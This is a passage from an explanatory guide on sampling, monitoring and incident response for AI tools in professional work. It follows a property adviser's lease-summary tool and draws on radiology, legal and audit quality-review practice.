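Having three reviewers vote on each scan still overstated the error rate by about three points. The best practical method in the simulation was to have three reviewers read the same 300 scans, use their disagreements to estimate how often a reported error is real, and correct the results of ordinary single reviews accordingly. This left a bias of 0.6 points. Most of the researchers worked for Covera Health, and they tested their own method on simulated reviewers, who may be more consistent than real ones. The adviser has an easier problem because a third surveyor can usually settle a dispute by reading the clause. For vaguer matters, such as repairing duties, having three surveyors mark the same summaries would show how much the result depends on the marker.

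### Random, stratified and targeted samples

Suppose 500 of the adviser's 5,000 summaries a year are for unusual properties, such as pubs and petrol stations, and 5% of these go out with a material error. The other 4,500 are for ordinary properties, and 1% of them have a material error. That makes 25 faulty summaries a year for unusual properties and 45 for ordinary ones, or 1.4% of the total.

A simple random sample gives every summary the same chance of selection. A stratified sample takes a set number at random from each group. A risk-targeted sample draws from the summaries where the firm expects to find errors. The table shows what a perfect second reader would find, on average, in 300 summaries.

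| Sample | Ordinary | Unusual | Errors found | Raw error rate | Rate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 270 | About 30 | 4.2 | 1.4% | Not needed |
| Stratified | 200 | 100 | 7 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Risk-targeted | 0 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | Impossible |

The stratified sample's raw rate is too high because a third of the sample comes from a group that makes up only a tenth of the work. To correct it, the firm weights each group's error rate by that group's share of all summaries:

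(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 1.4%

The targeted sample finds the most errors, but nobody can reweight it to estimate the overall error rate, because it contains no ordinary leases. A partner who multiplied its 5% error rate by 5,000 would conclude that 250 clients had faulty summaries, when the true number is 70.

In this example, the stratified sample estimates the overall error rate about as precisely as the simple random one, but it gives much more information about unusual properties. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If the adviser drew a simple random sample of 300 and found no errors, the limit for all summaries would be 1%, but the limit for unusual properties would be about 9.5%, because only 30 of the sampled summaries would cover them.

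Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, also warn against relying on an overall average. They add that clinicians' checks after a tool goes live are often manual and sporadic, and cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for such monitoring. Their paper covers predictive and diagnostic tools, not language models.

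The adviser uses the stratified method for its quarterly sample of 60 summaries, choosing 40 ordinary and 20 unusual ones. It also checks any summary that a surveyor or client has doubts about, but leaves those results out of the error rate.

### Rare errors and small firms

Rarer errors need larger samples because the error-free summaries in a sample provide little information about how often errors occur. To find the same number of errors when the error rate is half as high, a firm has to check twice as many summaries.

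| True error rate | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one error | Sample needed to estimate the rate to within half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | About 370 |
| 1% | 299 | About 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 15,400 |

Firm size makes little difference to these numbers, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule. The Royal College of Radiologists treats peer review of 5% of studies as a sign of good practice, according to *Quality Assurance of a Cross-Border and Sub-Specialized Teleradiology Service*. For the adviser, 5% would be 250 summaries a year. A firm of three surveyors that issues 400 summaries would check 20, and if none of the 20 contained an error, the error rate could still be about 14%.

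The simplest way for a small firm to get round this is to add up results over time. Five summaries a month make 60 in a year and 300 in five years, but the total is useful only if the tool, the instructions and the way surveyors review have stayed much the same. The adviser's supplier replaced its model without notice, and clean results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. A small firm may therefore never reach 300, because it should restart its count after any major change.

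Several firms that use the same tool could also pool their results. Five firms that each check 60 summaries have 300 between them. If they use the same marking criteria, they can share only the counts, without showing one another any leases. However, pooling is better for judging the tool than for judging any one firm's reviewers, because a pooled rate is an average. If four firms have an error rate of 0.5% and the fifth has 5%, the average is 1.4%, which would badly mislead the fifth firm's clients.

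The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total, but a firm with very little work can check a large share of it. If a firm issues 200 summaries and finds no errors in a random 100, it can be 95% confident that no more than four of the 200 (2%) are faulty. The formula would give 3%.

If even this is too much work, a small firm can spend its time on careful first reviews and use a few dip samples to look for obvious failures. It should report the result as "no errors in 12 summaries" rather than as an error rate of zero.

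### Peer review in radiology

Radiologists have sampled one another's work for years. In the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* programme, they do this as part of their ordinary work. When a radiologist reads a new scan and the patient has an earlier one of the same area, the radiologist scores the earlier report. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an error that a radiologist should avoid most of the time. For a 2 or a 3, the reviewer can add whether the error was likely to matter clinically.

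This is convenient, but patients who come back for another scan aren't a random sample of all patients, and the newer scan may clearly show something that was only faintly visible on the older one. Double reading also takes a lot of time. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* cites an estimate that reviewing 5% of just five types of examination would take one radiologist more than 60 hours a year. It also notes that reviewers know whose work they are scoring, which could bias a junior doctor reviewing a senior one.

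RADPEER reviewers typically disagree with fewer than 10% of reports, and they judge most of those disagreements clinically unimportant. In blinded research, disagreement can reach 30% or more, according to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*. Some people attribute the gap to radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues, but the article also points out that research studies contain more abnormal scans, so there is more to miss, and often record a wider range of findings than an ordinary report does. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22% in 46 studies. A firm comparing its rate with another's would first have to check that both counted the same things.

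Reviewers can score even a known discrepancy differently. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists used an older, four-point version of the RADPEER scale to rate cases in which two interpretations had differed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to two categories raised kappa only to 0.20. Reviewers should agree more when using the adviser's list of 25 facts because it leaves less to opinion.

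Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes how one American department compared random review with a targeted alternative over a year's work by ten abdominal radiologists. Nearly 1,700 random reviews revealed 44 minor discrepancies and nothing more serious. The radiologists also submitted 190 cases that they knew contained errors for discussion at a regular conference. Of these, 94 were significant and 36 were major.

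Jason Itri and his colleagues, who made the comparison, concluded that departments should consider moving away from RADPEER. Their argument is strong if the aim is to learn from mistakes, but their 190 cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because radiologists chose them because they contained errors. The two results may not conflict. If the department read 100,000 scans that year, 130 serious errors would be 0.13% of them, and a random sample of 1,700 scans would include none of those errors about 11% of the time. The American College of Radiology is preparing a replacement for RADPEER that combines scored reviews with case conferences, which seems better than giving up either.

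### Sampling lawyers' files

The Legal Aid Agency, which pays for publicly funded legal work in England and Wales, has practitioners review files from solicitors in the same field. Its *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) describes the current procedure, which reviewers have used in some form more than 6,600 times since 2005. A reviewer reads 12 files from a random sample, marks each against written criteria and rates the firm from 1 (excellence) to 5 (failure in performance). A rating of 4 or 5 is a breach of contract.

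Reviewers don't know whether the agency chose a firm because of concerns about its work or only because it had no recent rating. This is a good precaution, since a reviewer who expects poor files may mark them more harshly. The adviser could do the same by mixing summaries that clients have complained about with the randomly chosen ones, as long as the compliance officer counts the two groups separately.

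Twelve files are far too few to estimate an error rate. A firm with 12 good files could still have serious problems in up to 22% of its work. The agency doesn't claim otherwise, and its reviewers look for patterns and rate the firm overall without a formula. Good work on some files doesn't necessarily make up for poor work on others. This suits judging whether a firm is competent, but two reviewers could weigh the same 12 files differently, so the agency relies on training and moderation to keep them consistent. *The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier version in which the agency drew 20 files for reviewers to use 15, with the extras there in case some were unsuitable. Spare files are useful, but someone other than the firm under review should decide which to discard.

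An older Scottish scheme saved effort by sampling in two stages. Reviewers began with five random files from each firm and looked at more only if they had concerns. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *End of the peer show*, about 630 firms had gone through the process, 87 needed further review and 35 needed a wider examination of their files. The convener of the committee in charge concluded that the quality of advice across Scotland was good. The roughly 3,150 files sampled in the first stage are a respectable basis for a conclusion about the profession, but five files are much weaker evidence about any one firm. If a fifth of a firm's files were poor, there would still be a 33% chance that all five sampled files were good.

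Garfield.law, the first firm authorised in England to provide its services entirely through AI, helps businesses recover small debts. Its founder, the solicitor Philip Young, told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he was checking every document at launch and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in them. In August 2025, the hosts of the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* podcast still described him as reviewing every output. Checking everything first makes sense because it gives the firm an error rate to compare with later samples. Once it starts sampling, it should check some documents at random as well as the risky ones, because the error rate among risky documents alone would not be comparable with the earlier rate for all documents.

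### Why audit inspection rates are hard to interpret

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, selects audits to inspect both by risk and at random, and usually concentrates on the more complex or risky parts of each one. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. These figures aren't estimates for all Big Four audits, because inspectors chose most of the audits for their risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an industry body, warns against comparing firms or years directly.

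PCAOB inspectors examined 64 audits at each Big Four firm, and Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the probability of such a change by chance is 1 in 6,000. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the percentages alone can't show whether the audits improved, the PCAOB picked less risky ones, or its inspectors became more lenient.

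Smaller samples are even harder to interpret. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 30 audits in 2024 at BDO, another large firm. Even if those 30 had been a random sample, the true rate could have been from about 42% to 75%. The PCAOB now plans to look more at firms' systems of quality control and less at individual audits. This may reveal why audits go wrong, but without a steady sample of finished audits, it will be harder to tell whether fewer go wrong.

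The adviser can avoid much of this uncertainty by drawing every sample the same way and keeping its marking criteria fixed. It also adds five summaries from an earlier quarter to each new batch without telling the second readers. If they pass errors that their colleagues caught the first time, a falling error rate may only reflect more lenient marking.

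## Monitoring tools after approval and withdrawing them

A quarterly sample shows what the adviser's clients received, but the results can be three months old. If the supplier changes the tool in November, surveyors may send out hundreds of summaries before the next sample reveals a problem. The firm therefore needs measures it can check every week or month, and it should decide in advance which results would make it stop using the tool.

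### How an approved tool stops being fit

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies advise users to expect an AI model's performance to get worse over time as scanners, settings and patients change, even if the software stays the same.

The most obvious cause is a supplier update, such as the new model that arrived ten days before the adviser heard about it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those answers may have changed by chance, so to judge an update, a firm should run each test lease several times on both the old and new versions.

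Changes to a tool's inputs can do as much damage as changes to the tool itself. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medical device regulator. It describes an AI system for breast screening whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images, although the AI had not changed. The adviser's error rate could rise in a similar way if a seller's solicitor started sending photographs of leases instead of typed copies, or if the adviser won a client with 300 pubs, whose leases are harder to summarise.

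Sometimes the right answer changes while the documents stay the same, for example when doctors adopt a new threshold for diagnosing a disease. If Parliament changed the law on tenants' break rights, a summary that was accurate in August might mislead a client a year later. The firm's answer keys would be out of date too, so the tool could pass the old test and still give bad advice. Someone who keeps up with changes in the law has to review the keys.

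Staff may also use the tool for something nobody approved. For example, a surveyor in a hurry might upload a Scottish lease, which the tool wasn't approved for, and still get a fluent summary. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes such "off-label use" among the things a hospital should monitor. The adviser's compliance officer can search the upload log once a month for Scottish addresses and documents that aren't leases.

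These causes can overlap. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance has dropped, then looking for changes in the inputs, and finally checking whether the definition of a right answer has changed. Following this order won't prove what caused the drop, but it is a sensible way for the adviser to investigate.

### Stanford's three kinds of monitoring

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital group, has one of the most practical published frameworks for monitoring AI tools. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity covers whether the tool runs without errors and whether changes to the surrounding IT have affected it. Performance covers whether it remains accurate as medical practice changes. Impact covers whether clinicians and patients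 still benefit from it. For every measure, the monitoring plan must state when someone will review it, who must act if it changes and what they must do.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford monitors the integrity, performance and impact of ChatEHR, a system that lets language models work with a patient's whole medical record. One of its seven automated tasks flags inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care. To monitor integrity, staff log processing times and errors, and periodically extract some test patients' records again to check that the data still match. To monitor performance, they ask clinicians whether they agree with the tool's suggestions, and 81% of the feedback is positive. To monitor impact, they count referrals. Of the flagged patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable, 20% were referred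 to inpatient hospice care.

If those rates apply to the same group of patients, about 16 in every 100 suggestions lead to a referral. This may not be the tool's fault, since a family can decline hospice care. But a hospital that looked only at the 81% would have overestimated the tool's effect. Neither figure includes patients the tool missed, so someone has to check a sample of unflagged patients to find them.

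The adviser's plan follows Stanford's rule:

| Measure | Review | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or cut-off uploads | Weekly | IT manager | Fix the fault and redo the affected drafts |
| Documents outside the approved use | Monthly | Compliance officer | Discard the draft; have a surveyor write the summary |
| Drafts in which surveyors correct a material error | Monthly | Tool owner | Investigate if the number leaves its normal range |
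| Seeded errors that surveyors find | Quarterly | Tool owner | Change the review method if the rate falls |
| Material errors in finished summaries | Quarterly | Outside partner | Reconsider the approval if they exceed the handwritten rate |
| Time saved per summary | Every six months | Outside partner | Withdraw the tool if it no longer saves enough |

The first two rows concern integrity and proper use, the next three concern performance, and the last concerns impact. The firm could add many more measures, but each one needs a person with time to act on it.

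### When correct answers arrive late or never

A surveyor can check a tool's answer against the lease, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and sometimes it never finds out. In the meantime, the hospital can use quicker signals, though each is incomplete.

The simplest way to monitor an AI tool is to check whether its inputs and outputs look normal. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested the monitoring software behind the Leeds dashboard at two NHS trusts. They ran stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI tools as if the patients had just been scanned. The software flagged a small proportion of unusual images, mostly because of quality problems that staff could fix.

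It also tracked how often each tool reported each finding, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts, which add up evidence of a departure from the expected rate until the total crosses a limit. For each finding, they used one chart to detect a doubling in the odds of a positive result and another to detect a halving. They set the limits so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. A tool that reports 20 findings needs 40 charts, so a hospital should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed.

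These checks can't detect a new professional standard, because the X-rays look the same as before. They can also miss errors that cancel out. If a tool overlooks ten fractures and reports ten that aren't there, the total doesn't change.

The software in the study also kept raw data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data after that, so they could report the input and output results for only the other trust. The adviser should make sure its supplier keeps logs for longer than an investigation is likely to take.

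To see whether people agreed with the AI, the researchers then had four readers at each trust accept or reject its results for 18 X-rays on each of ten occasions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, which the researchers interpret as a sign of growing automation bias. They may be right, but the readers could also have learned what the tool does well. The trend can't separate the two explanations without correct answers for the X-rays, and including a few deliberate errors in the AI's results would help.

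#### Agreement among several models

Another approach is to compare the tool with other AI models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to look for bleeding on head scans, the same task as the commercial tool they wanted to monitor. Each model read the scan separately, and the software counted how many agreed with the tool. A radiologist could then take more care when few models agreed. The method needs no access to the commercial product's inner workings and, once in use, no correct answers to check against.

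They tried it on 2,919 scans:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The researchers point out that the method failed completely in only 4% of cases, the 138 in which all five models agreed on a wrong answer. But the tool made 592 errors in total, so unanimous agreement hid almost a quarter of them. Most of those 138 scans showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it. When all five models agreed, the tool was still wrong about 9% of the time. That rate may be higher than in ordinary practice, depending on the mix of scans, but it is too high for a radiologist to treat agreement as proof.

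The warnings were most useful when the tool reported bleeding. When it reported none and bleeding was rare (5% of scans), 1.4% of cases produced a false alarm, while accuracy improved by only 0.41%. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that performance differed by patients' sex, age and race. It also acknowledges that a hospital needs labelled scans to train the models, which smaller hospitals may not have. The original training set contained 18,370 scans.

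The adviser can have two general-purpose language models extract the break date from each lease and record how often all three systems agree. This requires no model training or manual checking of leases. A drop in agreement from one week to the next probably means something has changed. Steady agreement is weaker evidence, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as they did when six of them missed the same five contracts.

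#### Testing with few correct answers

If correct answers are expensive, a firm can use statistics to get more from a small number. Dolin and colleagues treat monitoring as a formal test. Let M₀ be the tool's accuracy at approval, M₁ its accuracy now, and τ the largest drop the organisation is willing to accept. The test starts from the assumption that the tool is still acceptable:

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

A monitoring test raises an alarm only if the new results would be unlikely assuming no decline in the tool's performance. The organisation chooses how often it will tolerate a false alarm, and larger samples make it easier to detect a real decline.

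To save effort, an organisation can have experts label the most informative cases, such as those where the model's predictions are least certain, using a selection method that keeps the test valid. It can also use a substitute for the correct answer. For example, a hospital might count readmissions within 30 days instead of waiting for 90-day results. Substitutes can become less reliable over time, so the hospital has to check them as well. Even then, a test can miss a gradual decline in the tool's performance, or one that affects only one group of patients.

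These methods weren't designed for language models, but the adviser can use the basic idea because it already has answer keys for 200 ordinary leases. After an update, it could rerun the tool on those leases and treat 14 or more faulty drafts as an alarm. A tool with an unchanged 4% error rate would set off the alarm about 3% of the time, and one whose rate had doubled to 8% would do so about 74% of the time. Marking the drafts takes 50 hours each time, so the firm reserves this test for important changes.

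#### What users report

User reports take little effort to collect and can reveal problems quickly. The adviser's surveyors noticed the missing break conditions within days, long before a monthly count would have shown anything unusual. However, according to Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's article on the dashboard, feedback and incident reports often fail to reveal a slow decline.

Users may also be satisfied with work that contains mistakes. At Stanford, staff can rate ChatEHR's answers to questions they ask in a chat window, but only about 5% of users do. Of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% were positive. Yet when Shah and colleagues used another language model to compare 719 summaries with the medical records, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. The checking model may have made mistakes, and some of the claims may have been trivial,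 but a hospital that relied on the ratings would have had little idea that the problem existed. Shah and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often users open the source documents, since people may check less as they get used to the tool.

### A control chart for the lease tool

The adviser can monitor the tool with almost no extra work by counting the corrections its surveyors already make to drafts every day. A control chart shows each month's count and the range to expect if nothing has changed.

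The firm produces about 417 drafts a month. The tool makes a material error in 4% of them and surveyors catch 65% of those, so the expected correction rate is 4% × 65%, or 2.6%. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the expected number:

Expected corrections = 417 × 0.026 = 10.8

Standard deviation = √(417 × 0.026 × 0.974) = 3.25

Limits = 10.8 ± (3 × 3.25) = 1.1 and 20.6

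The tool owner therefore investigates if surveyors correct more than 20 drafts in a month or fewer than 2. If nothing has changed, a count this high or low will occur by chance only about once in twenty years. She recalculates the limits if the number of drafts changes much, and doesn't count changes to drafts that were already right.

The chart detects a large deterioration in the tool reasonably well. If the error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, surveyors would correct about 22 drafts a month, and the chart would have a 60% chance of raising an alarm in the first month. It is slow to detect smaller changes, and if the error rate rose only to 6%, the chance of an alarm would be about one in seven each month.

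A more serious weakness is that the correction rate depends on the surveyors as well as the tool. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) asks when data that a system generates in normal use can support claims about how well it works. The adviser's corrections are a good example of the difficulty:

| What changes | Tool's error rate | Detection rate | Corrections a month | Faulty summaries sent a month | Chance of an alarm each month |
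|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 65% | 11 | 6 | Under 1% |
| The tool gets worse | 8% | 65% | 22 | 12 | About 60% |
| Surveyors catch less | 4% | 30% | 5 | 12 | 4% |
| Both | 8% | 32.5% | 11 | 23 | Under 1% |
| The tool improves | 1.85% | 65% | 5 | 3 | 4% |

If the surveyors' detection rate fell from 65% to 30%, they would correct about 5 drafts a month. That is well inside the limits, so the chart would probably raise no alarm while the number of faulty summaries reaching clients doubled. If the tool also got worse, the chart could look normal while almost four times as many faulty summaries reached clients.

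The owner can make the chart more sensitive by also investigating three months in a row with 6 or fewer corrections. Such a run would almost never happen by chance, and she would catch the fall in detection after about five months on average. But she still wouldn't know the reason for the run, because the surveyors would make the same number of corrections if the tool had improved. To find out, she has to check how many of the seeded errors they find. If they still find about 65%, the tool is probably better, but a rate of 30% would be a reason to worry about the reviews.

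### What the large audit firms measured

None of the six audit firms in the Financial Reporting Council's 2025 review formally measured how their tools affected audit quality. They mostly monitored the more widely used tools, counting how many audit teams used them, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage of certain tools with targets.

Emily Jefferis, KPMG's head of audit quality in the UK, defended the firm's approach in Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality*, calling the effect of AI on quality "a subjective matter". She said KPMG carefully monitors the adoption of all its tools and was close to its aim of having every auditor use AI on every engagement.

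She has a point about the difficulty, because there are no known correct answers to check an audit against, and one that missed a fraud can look sound for years. But adoption is a poor measure of quality, because a tool that every auditor uses could be making every audit slightly worse. A firm could start by measuring something narrower, such as how often its internal reviewers find that a team misunderstood a tool's output. The regulator noted that the firms sometimes considered tools when they investigated the causes of poor audits, so some of this information may already exist. At the time of the review, the firms were planning to improve their monitoring.

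### When to approve a tool again

Most of the six firms recertified a tool only when it changed. They usually relied on the tool's owner to notice changes, and two required the owner to confirm each year that nothing significant had happened. This confirmation helps only if the owner knows about any changes. The adviser's tool owner could have signed such a form in good faith during the ten days before she heard about the new model.

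One firm also required every tool to be recertified at least every three years. This is a useful backstop for stable software, since the firm's methodology may have changed even if the tool hasn't. Three years is too long for a tool based on a language model, because the supplier may replace the model several times in that period. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests short licences with a "sunset" clause for systems that keep changing and that nobody can monitor. The adviser's approval is similar because it lasts only six months.

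The firm doesn't wait for the six months to end if one of these things happens:

- the supplier changes the model, or anyone at the firm changes the tool's instructions
- the firm starts receiving a new type of lease or document format
- the law or a professional standard changes what a summary should contain
- surveyors want to use the tool for another task
- the control chart or a sample gives a warning that the owner can't explain

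Most updates don't justify repeating the whole 350-hour exercise. After a routine update, the owner first reruns the 20 test leases with conditional break rights and spends about five hours marking the results. If three or more of the 20 drafts omit a condition, the owner runs the longer test on 200 leases. In August, the tool omitted a condition in 3 of 80 runs. At that rate, a rerun would produce three or more faulty drafts about 4% of the time. If the new version omitted a condition in one draft in five, it would do so about 79% of the time.

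Audit firms also have to stop staff using out-of-date versions. The six firms generally did this by remotely deleting old versions from staff computers or blocking unauthorised downloads, rather than by monitoring use directly. Online tools avoid the problem because everyone gets the current version, but a customer may then be unable to keep using the version it tested. The adviser's lawyer should ask the supplier to keep the old model available for a month after each change.

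### Suspending or retiring a tool that people depend on

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have an owner and "stop rules". Such rules are easier to agree before anyone is under pressure to keep a tool running. Rotalinti and colleagues propose two thresholds, one for a warning and a higher one for action. They would suspend a diagnostic tool, if necessary, after a sudden, severe change, and would monitor it more closely and plan a correction after a small, gradual one.

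The adviser treats three faulty drafts in the 20-lease test as a warning, and surveyors write the break clause section by hand until the owner knows more. Fourteen faulty drafts in the 200-lease test are a reason to suspend the tool. At that 7% error rate, surveyors would have to catch 79% of faulty drafts to match the quality of handwritten summaries, but they catch only about 65%.

While the tool is suspended, each surveyor loses about two hours a day. The team could manage that for a week but probably not for three months. The firm therefore decides in advance which clients come first, which deadlines it can move and where it can find temporary surveyors. It also has to deal with drafts that are already in the system. The log records which version of the tool produced each draft, so the owner can hold back the affected ones and have surveyors recheck them against the lease.

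Some tools are harder to switch off. A hospital that relies on sepsis alerts can't simply stop them overnight, because nurses may have stopped making the checks that the alerts replaced. It has to bring back the old checks first, make sure it has enough staff to do them, and tell everyone when the alerts will end. If a fault is too dangerous to leave the alerts running that long, the hospital needs extra staff on the wards the same day.

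A supplier can also force an organisation to withdraw a tool by ending technical support or going out of business, and *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* recommends having a removal plan ready for this. Stanford is less vulnerable to this because ChatEHR can use models from several companies. When a model is due to be discontinued, staff rerun the tests for each automated task and choose a replacement. Only some of the six audit firms had written policies for retiring tools, and the Financial Reporting Council encouraged the others to prepare them.

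Retiring the lease tool without a replacement would add about 5,000 hours of work a year, roughly the workload of three full-time surveyors. The adviser should test a new tool or recruit staff before setting an end date. It should also download the logs and drafts while it still has access, in case a client brings a claim years later. The lawyer then asks the supplier to confirm in writing that it has deleted the leases, the IT manager removes everyone's access, and the compliance officer updates the register.

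### What monitoring costs smaller organisations

Many organisations do much less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which only 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. In an interview for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an executive at a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier the hospital had monitored nothing. It began with one check a year because that was better than none.

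Stanford pays only about $1,500 a month in model fees to run ChatEHR's chat window, but much more for a team that includes data scientists, software engineers and product managers, with help from university researchers. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a challenge for health systems with limited resources. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) suggests a more realistic minimum, which is for a health system to set a monitoring schedule, name the measures that staff must report, and decide which results would make it reconsider the tool.

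A small firm also has too little data for some methods. Three surveyors who produce 400 summaries a year would expect less than one correction a month, and in 42% of months they would make none. A control chart would need four corrections in a month to raise an alarm. If the tool's error rate doubled, the chance of an alarm in any month would be only about 9%.

Such a firm would do better to rerun the 20 leases with conditional break rights every quarter and after each update it hears about. Four rounds take 20 hours a year, and reading the logs and surveyors' complaints for an hour a month adds 12. The total of 32 hours is 8% of the 400 hours the tool saves. The firm can't detect a small decline this way, so it still has to review each draft thoroughly.

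Suppliers could do more of the monitoring because they can see how a tool performs for all their customers, while each customer sees only a few errors. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. An independent body would oversee the monitoring, because suppliers are often reluctant to reveal how their models work. Until that happens, a small firm can ask for notice of every model change and for the supplier's own test results before and after it, since without either the firm may first learn of a change from a client.

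## Responding when an AI error gets through

After the supplier replaced its model without notice, two of the adviser's surveyors rechecked the break clauses in about 90 summaries that clients had already received. This took them a day, at ten minutes per summary. They found two that omitted a condition. One was for a tenant that wants to leave an office early and plans to serve notice on Monday. The summary doesn't mention that the tenant must have paid all its rent by the break date. If the tenant falls one instalment behind, it could lose its right to leave.

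### Eight steps

The adviser takes the first three steps on the day it discovers the error.

1. Contain the harm. The client's partner phones the tenant and asks it not to rely on the summary. The tool owner has already restricted the tool and can suspend it on her own authority.
2. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone edits the summary, the IT manager copies the lease, the prompts and settings, the tool's draft, the surveyor's changes and the version the client received. He records which model produced the draft, turns off automatic deletion and asks the supplier to keep its logs.
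3. Tell the people affected. The partner confirms in writing what the summary left out. The lawyer notifies the insurer and works out whether the firm must tell a regulator. If the error had exposed tenants' personal data and put them at risk, for example, the firm would normally have 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office.
4. Correct the work. A surveyor who had no part in the original rewrites the section from the lease, and a colleague checks it.
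5. Search for similar errors. The tool owner looks for other summaries that share a possible cause with the faulty one.
6. Find the cause. The outside partner leads, with the IT manager explaining the tool and a surveyor explaining the review.
7. Change the process. The tool owner proposes a change and the outside partner approves it.
8. Check that the change worked. The compliance officer tests it a few weeks later.

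Corrections need as much checking as the original work. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

Which summaries the firm rechecks depends on what it thinks went wrong. The adviser has checked those drafted by the new model, but the surveyor who missed the rent condition may also have been rushing. According to the log, she signed eight summaries that afternoon, when she normally reviews two a day. The owner therefore also rechecks summaries that any surveyor signed on an unusually busy day. The old model sometimes omitted break conditions too, so the owner checks a random sample of earlier summaries and widens the search if she finds an error.

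The firm changes the software to hide the draft's break section until the surveyor types in the conditions from the lease. It also limits each surveyor to four reviews a day. To test these changes, the compliance officer deliberately removes 20 conditions from drafts over two months, including some in busy weeks. In the first seeded-error test, surveyors found only four of ten omissions. Finding 16 of 20 would be good evidence of improvement, although the true detection rate could be from about 58% to 92%.

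### When the insurer wants silence

Professional indemnity policies commonly forbid a firm from admitting liability or offering compensation without the insurer's consent. The insurer may want to appoint lawyers before anyone speaks to the client, but some clients can't wait, such as a tenant who is serving notice on Monday.

The partner can tell the tenant what it needs to know without conceding negligence or discussing money. He might write: "Our summary left out a condition in clause 8. You must have paid all rent due by the break date. Please don't rely on the summary until we send a corrected version." He can also apologise, because under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology in England and Wales is not in itself an admission of negligence. The lawyer should agree this approach with the insurer when the firm buys the policy, so that nobody has to negotiate it in a hurry after an error.

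Investigations raise a similar conflict, because a lawyer may want to keep the findings confidential in case the client sues, while the surveyors need to know what went wrong. English law generally protects an internal report from disclosure only if the firm wrote it mainly for litigation. The adviser therefore keeps a short factual timeline that its staff can read, and the lawyer writes a separate assessment of liability.

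Court cases suggest that it is better to correct an AI error promptly than to wait. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a New York case in which one party's lawyer sent another a detailed list of false citations and asked for a correction. The other lawyer did nothing. After further AI-generated filings and untrue answers at a hearing, the judge entered default judgment, so the client lost the case. By contrast, *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a San Jose judge refused to sanction a lawyer over an alleged fake citation because she had promptly corrected the brief. *Parade of Horribles* (NWSidebar, 2026) concludes from an Oregon case that a firm may avoid sanctions if it is forthright with the court.

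### Sullivan & Cromwell

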